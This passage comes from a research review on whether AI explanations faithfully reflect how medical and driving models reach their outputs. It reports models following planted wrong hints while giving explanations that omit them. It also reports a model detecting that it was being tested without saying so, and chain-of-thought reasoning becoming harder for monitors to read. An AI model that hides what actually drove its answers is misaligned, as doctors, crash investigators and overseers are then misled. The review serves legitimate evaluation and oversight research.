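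Surprisingly, correct answers had lower scores (0.212) than wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models reach many right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. There are two simpler explanations. Easy questions, which models get right, often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one doesn't change the answer. Models' answers also tend to vary more from run to run on questions they get wrong, which raises the score by chance. If two runs disagreed 19 percentage points more often on those questions, that alone would produce the whole gap. Scores were also higher on hard questions and lower where a model answered consistently, which fits these explanations. Shortcuts may still play a part, but showing this would require removing related clues together and comparing the results with reruns of the unchanged questions.

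*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It studies models that decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that none of its stated reasons still applied. The strongest of the ordinary language-model systems changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%. Redundancy among the stated reasons can't explain the unchanged decisions, because the edits dealt with all of them. Either the stated reasons didn't determine the decision, or the model left others out. However, another language model checked the edits, so some may have failed unnoticed.

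The paper's own system uses fixed rules to calculate the decision from named conditions, so the stated conditions determine the decision. As with a concept bottleneck model, an investigator still has to check that the system extracted those conditions correctly from the patient's record.

### Rephrasing the case

Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question in three ways. The share of rephrased questions to which a model gave its original answer ranged from 0.49 for OpenBioLLM to 0.90 for MedGemma. OpenBioLLM often changed its answer even when the wording stayed the same, so the rephrasing accounts for only part of its result.

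Rewriting a case can also change its facts. In the newborn's case, one version led GPT-4o-mini to a different answer, a deletion on chromosome 5. As printed, that version replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features," a vaguer description that fits more conditions. Another version adds low-set ears. A clinician should compare the versions with the original before anyone attributes a changed answer to the wording.

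Bolla and colleagues also warn that a second model's agreement on an answer may not confirm the first one's reasoning. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% is poor evidence for it, because when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Much of the difference between lists may come from wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one and "overriding great vessel" in another.

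### Planting a wrong answer

Hint tests have produced clearer results. When Afolabi and colleagues added "Hint: the correct answer is" and a wrong letter, the models usually chose that letter:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy with the wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
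| Acknowledged using the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint, so acknowledging the hint revealed its influence but did not reduce it. Claude never acknowledged a correct hint.

A model can be working properly when it follows a hint, since a user who says what the correct answer is may well be right. The problem is that the model's explanation then attributes the answer entirely to the patient's symptoms. The models had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, which made them more likely to leave out the hint. The software searched for set phrases and may have missed subtler acknowledgements, but that seems unlikely to explain an acknowledgement rate close to zero.

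A subtler cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues put the correct answer in position B in every worked example, then asked a question whose correct answer was in another position. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Turpin and colleagues had earlier found that such patterns could sway models. Newer models may be more resistant, or the questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

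Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 and has since superseded, and two models whose full chain of thought readers can see. They used 8,627 questions and two kinds of misleading sentence: a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% after the assertion. The figures were 43% and 62% for gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, and 63% and 73% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.4 did better than the older ChatGPT, but the questions and the wording of the hints differed, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

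The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 points when it came from the patient. In the invented case, a doctor's "probable pneumonia" in the referral letter could therefore have far more influence than the patient's suspicion. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that a mistaken diagnosis can enter a record this way and pass from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

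Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 1,153 of the questions to see how often the models mentioned the misleading sentence. GPT-5.4's visible answers left out the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of those answers gave the wrong option it asserted. GPT-5.4 therefore gave the asserted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion in about 53% of all cases (0.87 × 0.61). It left out the made-up clinical claims about half the time, but only 2% of those answers gave the wrong option it had been offered. An answer that leaves out a claim may be perfectly faithful if the claim had no effect on it.

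Gpt-oss-120b left the assertion out of 93% of its visible answers, but it left the misleading sentences out of only 2% to 6% of its chains of thought. But a mention shows only that the sentence came up in the reasoning, and the model may still give a different reason for its choice.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for answers influenced by something other than the medical evidence. At a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of clean answers, it caught 46% of the misled decisions when it read gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, and 78% when it also had a description of what misled reasoning looks like. From visible answers alone, it never caught more than 32%, even with the description. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the description came from the same data as the test. A hospital that uses a commercial model usually gets only the visible answer, so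 an investigator there would do better to delete the suspicious sentence and rerun the case.

A hint can shape a chain of thought that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such chains from the small DeepSeek model, each ending in the wrong answer. They cut each chain at many points, attached the opening part to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. Since the hint was gone, any remaining tendency towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning text. When the hint was made-up evidence, the wrong answer became as likely as not about a third of the way through the typical chain. When the hint merely asserted an answer, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through. That might mean the reasoning turned towards the asserted answer late, but models may also settle late on answers that no hint has influenced, and the study had no chains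 written without a hint for comparison.

### What readers can judge

Afolabi and colleagues also collected the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated them without knowing which model had written which:

| Average rating out of 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
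| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness among the three models, while laypeople trusted them about equally. Laypeople found Gemini easiest to understand, although physicians rated it least accurate and least complete. Laypeople tended to place more trust in Gemini's more accurate answers, but they hardly did so for the other two models. The panels were small and the members of each agreed only moderately with one another, so the finer differences may not be reliable.

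The paper uses the physicians' ratings to measure faithfulness, but physicians can judge only how plausible an explanation is by reading it. Jiang and colleagues find the same limitation in the guides medical schools use to score students' written reasoning. These guides assume that what someone writes is a meaningful account of how they reasoned, which may not be true of a language model.

Jiang and colleagues reviewed ways of scoring clinical reasoning and found faithfulness to be the weakest area, with only one clinical ablation study, by Afolabi and colleagues. Their search was not exhaustive, and Bolla and colleagues' work adds slightly to this evidence. Nearly all of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exam questions. Jiang and colleagues found no faithfulness test for free-text reasoning about a patient's records over time, though such reasoning is closer to what a doctor would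 ask a model to do.

### Checking claims about missing tests

Some explanations include predictions that software can check. Kamalov, whose dementia model credited tests it had never received, also had four language models turn its results into 51,200 short reports for doctors. A report might state that the amyloid scan is missing and that getting one would not change the assessment. Kamalov had hidden the scan result himself, so he could restore it and check whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points.

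| Instructions to the language model | Missing tests acknowledged: three small open models / Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Correct claims about whether a missing test would matter: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, missing tests not named | 48% / 90% | 39% / 17% |
| Free text, missing tests named | 88% / 88% | 27% / 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% / 95% | 41% / 82% |
| Template, with false claims sent back for correction | 84% / 95% | 69% / 99.9% |

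Naming the missing tests made the small models much more likely to acknowledge them, but did not improve their claims about what those tests would show. The small models usually overstated the value of another test, while Claude more often claimed it would make no difference. A doctor who believed Claude's free-text reports might skip a useful scan.

Sending false claims back to the model worked only for the kinds of claim the checking software could detect. The software missed nearly all the mistakes about whether a finding raised or lowered the patient's risk, and the small models got about one in eight of those claims wrong even after checking. They also wrongly listed a test as missing in 3.0% of reports on patients with complete data. The fixed template eliminated this error, probably because it had a field that the model could fill with "none".

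### Reading a model's internal activity

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal numbers, called activations, can also look for influences that the model's text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had detected it was being tested, although its output did not mention this.

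In the invented case, such a description might refer to the "probable pneumonia" in the referral letter as the model produced its answer, even if the explanation cited only the cough and the temperature. An investigator would then have a good reason to delete those words and rerun the case. But the description would not prove that the letter determined the answer, because a model can represent information internally without using it. The description is also an explanation from a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not explicitly train for faithfulness, though they checked their main findings with other methods. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical studies that examine internal activity in this way. A hospital that rents a model over the internet also usually has no access to its activations.

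Such tools may be needed more as written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

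## Checking the reasons a driving model gives

Suppose the car in the invented crash runs a vision-language-action model, and its log contains the sentence "Slowing for a pedestrian at the crossing" next to the planned path. The model may have braked because it registered a phantom pedestrian, which would fit the sentence. Or it may have braked because of a shadow, or because cars in its training data usually slow down at crossings, and then produced the sentence that most often goes with braking there. An investigator can test these explanations with the same kinds of edits and reruns as for a medical language model and, because the output is a path, can also measure how far each edit moves it.

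### How the text connects to the path

In some models, the text can influence the path because the part that produces the path reads the text. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with units that each stand for a short movement, so it calculates every movement from both the text and the images. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model with a separate path decoder. The decoder starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which define about six seconds of driving. At each step, it reads the internal numbers that the language model calculated for the camera images, the car's recent motion and the text. Because the text is only one of three inputs, the decoder may learn to rely almost entirely on the other two.

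The planner in ORION, another driving model, receives a hidden summary rather than the text itself. This summary is a list of numbers that the language model calculates from the scene and the preceding text, so a sentence can affect the path only if it changes those numbers.

OmniDrive produces both text and a path, but the part that plans the path does not take the text as input, so editing the text can't change the path. The text may still explain the path accurately, but it played no part in planning it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

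### Editing the model's own reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (October 2026) tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from the public DriveLM collection and 349 from another, PhysicalAI-AV. Each model first wrote its reasoning about a scene. The researchers then edited that text, fed it back with the same images and random seed, and recorded the new path.

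They measured the change with the average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching points on two paths. For paths with *H* points,

ADE = (1/*H*) × sum over points *i* of the distance between *wᵢ* and *w′ᵢ*

Developers normally use ADE to compare a model's path with a human driver's. Here, both paths come from the same model, so a large value means that the edit changed the path a lot, not that the car drove badly.

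A model may react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each piece of reasoning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.90 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.25 metres, the effect is 0.65 metres. As a yardstick, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average effects in metres:

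| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision reversed | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
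| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

In the last row, reversing the decision means, for example, changing "Nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "Nudge right" because of a truck on the left. Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.639 metres further than paraphrasing did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the reversal had 19% of that effect (0.639 / 3.28). Negating the decision had 18%, and inserting a decision from another scene had 14%.

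Deleting the text moved Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. The model can still use the text, since the three edits to the decision did move the path. When the text was deleted, the images were probably enough to produce the same path, just as either pale patch alone was enough in the earlier X-ray example.

AutoVLA and ORION showed nearly the opposite pattern. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots usually moved their paths more than changing its meaning did. Reversing ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Both models seem to need some text in the usual place, perhaps because their training always included it, but its content matters much less.

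Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. This is hard to judge from the comparison with blanked cameras, which doesn't show how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the reversed text. Suppose a car would have passed a truck while half a metre to the right of its lane's centre. If it follows the reversed text exactly and passes half a metre to the left of centre, its path moves by at most one metre. A car travelling at 36 km/h that brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead of keeping its speed will be about 12 metres from its original path on average over six seconds. An average of 0.639 metres could mean that the model largely followed reversed nudges, or that it almost never followed reversed decisions to stop. Separate results for each kind of decision would help to distinguish these possibilities.

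An investigator of a single crash can avoid this problem. For the invented car, the investigator would replace "Slowing for a pedestrian at the crossing" with "The crossing is clear, so keep the current speed", then rerun the model many times to see whether the car still brakes. If it does, the original sentence was not necessary for the braking, although the model may still have mistaken something in the image for a pedestrian.

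### When the text and the path point different ways

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. They took the scenes in which the text announced a move to the left or right, and recorded on which side the path ended:

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
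| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo-1.5 did no better than chance, but this may not mean its text is worthless, because the text may describe movements that the car later reverses. The Alpamayo models learned from labels that include an "in-lane nudge", a temporary shift within the lane to leave more room for an obstacle. A car that nudges right around a truck and returns to the centre of its lane may end up on neither the left nor the right.

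The curve of the road can also outweigh a nudge. A car at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres in six seconds. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, which a driver would barely notice, it ends up about 3.5 metres to one side of its original heading. If the bend goes left and the car nudges half a metre to the right, its path still ends about 3 metres to the left, so the test counts a mismatch. If most of the stated moves were nudges and the roads curved either way equally often, a perfectly consistent model would score close to 50%.

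Manalu and colleagues report no control for either effect. They could measure the path from the centre of the lane instead of from the car's starting direction, and use the largest shift instead of the final position. AutoVLA's gap of 7.06 metres suggests that its text was mostly about upcoming turns, which this test can score correctly. The comparison between the two kinds of model is therefore unfair to the Alpamayo models, though some of their mismatches may well be real.

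AutoVLA scored high, with text that matched its path about nine times in ten, but reversing the decision in that text moved the path only 8% to 10% as much as blanking the cameras did. This is probably because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow from it without the text influencing the path.

### Removing the object that the text names

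To test the link between the images and the text, Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck. Software filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections. People then checked the results, which left 157 usable cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The models then wrote new reasoning and planned new paths.

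None of the new texts treated the missing object as still present. This suggests that the texts were based on what the cameras showed and were not just standard sentences. But the new path did not always match the new text. Alpamayo-1.5's original text described a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the new text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path hardly changed.

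Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no count, so it is unclear how common they are. A useful control would be to erase an object the text did not mention. If this moved the path just as much, the named object would have had no special influence.

This test is harder to apply to the invented crash because there was no pedestrian to erase. The investigator would have to guess what the model mistook for one, such as a shadow or a signpost, and edit that out. If both the sentence and the braking disappear, whatever was removed probably caused both, but if only the sentence disappears, something else caused the braking.

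### Results from other driving models

The idea that the text may be a by-product is older than these tests. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, call it the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. They trained several versions of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on about 50,000 scenes of human driving, leaving out different kinds of information. The scores below measure how well each version planned three seconds ahead, with 100 as the best:

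| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning text, and the car's speed, recent motion and route | 92.56 |
| The same without reasoning text | 92.58 |
| The same without reasoning text or images | 92.92 |
| Images and reasoning text only | 54.56 |

They also replaced the decision in the first model's text with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

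These scores support the hypothesis less than they seem to. A car's speed and recent motion largely determine where it will be in three seconds, so even a model that couldn't see the road scored 92.92. Because the test hardly requires vision, it can't show much about whether reasoning matters in situations where the model needs to see the road. Another of their tests is more convincing. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned path switched sides too. In every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for going the original way.

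Manalu and colleagues say their work fills a gap because Song and colleagues did not edit the meaning of the text. But Song and colleagues did edit the meaning when they swapped the decision, although they did not include a paraphrase control.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) tests models with questions about causes. In one example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle on the right. The car keeps going because of the light, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping into the road, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The researchers put 7,285 questions about such distinctions to ten driving models and three general ones. The best, a general model, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%, though the scoring marked an answer wrong if the software couldn't read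 it.

Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between the share of correct answers and the path error was −0.1, where 0 means no relationship. With only 13 models, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether a model's text influences its own path. Chembu and colleagues tested this directly in a single scene by replacing the models' reasoning with text that called for conflicting actions, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. This is compatible with the average of 0.639 metres in Manalu and colleagues' test, because an average can combine many scenes with no effect and a few with a large one.

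| Study | Models | Effect of changing the stated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 trained for the study, OmniDrive, GPT-4o | Almost no change in score (one Qwen2.5-VL version) |
| Manalu and colleagues | AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 | From none to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
| Chembu and colleagues | Ten driving models, including ORION, OmniDrive and Alpamayo-1.5, and three general ones | No change for Alpamayo-1.5 in one scene |

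All three studies find that a model can produce sensible text and a good path without the text having determined the path. They differ on how much the text influences the path, and *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a model in which that influence is large. When the researchers gave this model altered reasoning, its performance on navigation decisions fell by about a factor of ten. They suspected that it might just be copying phrases such as "turn right", so they repeated the test with altered versions of the reasoning it had written for each scene, and performance collapsed again. However, the alterations seem to have worked mainly by changing direction words, so copying could still explain the results.

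These results vary so much that an investigator can't assume a finding about one model holds for another, or even for the next version of the same model.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

Developers have tried to strengthen the link through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's researchers translated each planned path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate". Software then compared these with the behaviour described in the text. The model got a reward of 1 if the speed and the steering both matched, and 0 otherwise. A second reward came from another AI model, which graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text. The results are for a small version with half a billion parameters:

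| Training | Reasoning grade | Text and path matched | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good reasoning and for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |

The second row shows that explanations can become more plausible but less accurate, so reading them is not enough to judge them. Rewarding the model for better reasoning raised its grade by almost half, but its explanations matched the path less often than before. Adding the reward for matching corrected this and also reduced the path error.

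But a model can earn the matching reward either by learning to follow its text or by learning to write text that predicts the path it would have planned anyway. The reward is the same in both cases, though the text helps cause the path only in the first. AutoVLA's results on turns show that the text and the path can agree closely even when the text has little influence on the path.

The edits by Manalu and colleagues offer some evidence that reward training makes a model's path depend more on its text, as well as improving the predictions. They report that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, and that Alpamayo-1.5 differs only in having also had reinforcement learning. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.101 metres and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.600 metres. However, this compares only two models and doesn't show which reward was responsible.

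In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) extended the reward to the whole chain of reasoning. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links: from the image to the scene description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the decision, from the justification to the path, and from the decision to the path. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in 61.4% of outputs from a model trained with this critic. The figure was 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 27.7% for the model before either kind of training. The critic's reward made the paths somewhat less accurate, raising the error from 4.17 metres to 4.32.

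Training for accurate paths alone raised consistency by almost 16 percentage points, even though that training didn't reward the text for matching the path. As a model learns to drive better, its path and its description of the scene may agree more often just because each is more often right.

Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They counted how often a model's reasoning and path both responded appropriately and matched each other. They report that their model did this 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 (7.6% compared with 4.6%), but that is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. Google's Gemini labelled the data for training the critic, created the hazards and judged the results, so anything it tends to miss could affect every stage. Four people checked a sample of its labels, and it agreed with their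 majority view in 87% to 95% of cases.

The paper acknowledges that a faithful explanation must be consistent with the path, but that consistency isn't enough, because a model can produce a fully consistent text while calculating the path in some other way. A mismatch between text and path is therefore useful evidence that the explanation is wrong, but when they match, it is necessary to edit the text and rerun the model to find out whether the explanation is faithful.

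Tying the text to the path may also make a model worse at answering questions. Chembu and colleagues compared each of four driving models with a general model built on the same language model. OpenREAD's accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower than its general counterpart's, while Alpamayo-1.5's was 33.7 points lower. The researchers attribute much of the difference to rewards that tie reasoning to ordinary driving paths instead of grading the answers separately. Four pairs are too few to establish this, but a developer who adds such a reward should check that the model can still identify causes correctly.

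### Taking reasons from a planner's log

Most driving models learn to write reasons from text written after the event. For *Alpamayo-R1*, human labellers and GPT-5 worked from recordings of driving and wrote down the driver's probable reasons for acting. A model trained on such text is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a plausible but unfaithful text generator.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, took the reasons from software that really did use them. They ran three rule-based planners in a simulator and logged the active safety rules, the paths each planner considered, the reasons it rejected some of them, and its final choice. Software turned each log into text, and the researchers trained a model to produce both the text and the path. The path error at three seconds compares the model's path with the planner's:

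| Cameras and training text | Path error at 3 seconds | Paths beyond the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three cameras, no reasoning | 0.47 m | 8.30% |
| Three cameras, detailed reasoning | 0.26 m | 6.40% |
| Eight cameras, no reasoning | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Eight cameras, detailed reasoning | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

These are large gains, although all the tests were in simulation and the model never faced the consequences of its own driving. They show that the planner's reasons are useful for learning to drive. Gao and colleagues also argue that the reasons are tied to the action by construction, because the same calculation produced both.

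That is true of the planner, but the model that learns from it is a different system. It may write that it rejected gentle braking because a pedestrian was too close, without ever having calculated a path with gentle braking. In the invented crash, such a sentence would seem to supply the rejected alternatives that the DSSAD leaves out. An investigator who believed it could send the developer looking for a fault in a comparison that never took place. Gao and colleagues did not edit the model's text to see whether its path changed to match, so whether its stated reasons are faithful remains untested.

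If the rule-based planner itself drives the car, its log is much better evidence, because the logged rules and scores determined the path. But a reader can't tell from the log whether the list of objects the planner received was correct.

### Text in cars on public roads

There is little public evidence on whether robotaxis in service use written reasoning to choose a path. Gao and colleagues state in passing that driverless fleets run rule-based planners specialised for different situations, but cite no source. Waymo's explanation of its school bus recall involved separate features for predicting intentions and making way for buses. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' claim but doesn't rule out a language model elsewhere in the system. The text that a Waymo car sent to a remote agent in Austin was a question rather than a reason for an action.

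NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle, which drove through city streets without human intervention while the model generated its reasoning as text. This was a demonstration, not a passenger service, but it showed that a car can generate such text fast enough to use while driving. The whole calculation took 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to generate the text. A version without text took 29.

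The delay gives companies a reason to leave the text out. Tang and colleagues describe systems that learn from written reasoning in training and then drive with little or none of it. Such a car might have no reasoning in its log, yet its maker could still have a language model write a convincing explanation after a crash. An investigator given an explanation should ask when the software wrote it and whether the path decoder received it. Summaries of the UN rules for the DSSAD don't mention such text, so the answers would probably have to come from the manufacturer's logs.

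## Showing explanations to clinicians and passengers

A faithful explanation is of little use if the reader doesn't notice the mistake it reveals. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested whether hospital clinicians would notice. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the details and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. The clinicians judged two patients without help, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

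One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and changed as follows:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
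| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps made a difference of about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the damage the biased models did.

The heatmaps of the age-based model seem to have been faithful, since the model used the patient's age and the maps highlighted the bones. The clinicians saw these maps and still followed the model. They may have taken the odd highlighting for ordinary imprecision, which would have been reasonable, since Chapagai and colleagues found that a badly placed heatmap is a very poor indicator of whether a diagnosis is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can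 review it. This trial is strong evidence that heatmaps alone do not make such a review effective, although the clinicians were judging written cases, not treating patients.

### Survey ratings and diagnostic accuracy

Clinicians usually rate explanations highly, but their ratings are a poor guide to whether their diagnoses improve. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. These are the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly:

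| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figure of 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the benefit came from the predictions shown with them. One of the studies the review cites as positive is the one mentioned earlier, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The prediction therefore added 5.2 points, while the heatmap added 0.8, which was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, so even the 0.8 may have come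 from looking at the scan again. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding detail to the explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. The review rates all three studies as having a low risk of bias, a rating it gives to only eight studies in total. The typical study had ten clinicians, and the review automatically rates any study with fewer than ten as having a high risk of bias.

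Even the ratings for understanding may be too high. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

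| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the radiologists made these errors even though the system could also display a heatmap.

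Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, points out that the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% unaided, the right suggestions added about 20 points and the wrong ones took away about 40. If it would have scored 30%, most of the gap came from the right suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the radiologists' answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

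Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. Sánchez describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Missing flags, like false ones, can therefore mislead doctors, and a missing flag usually comes with no explanation to check.

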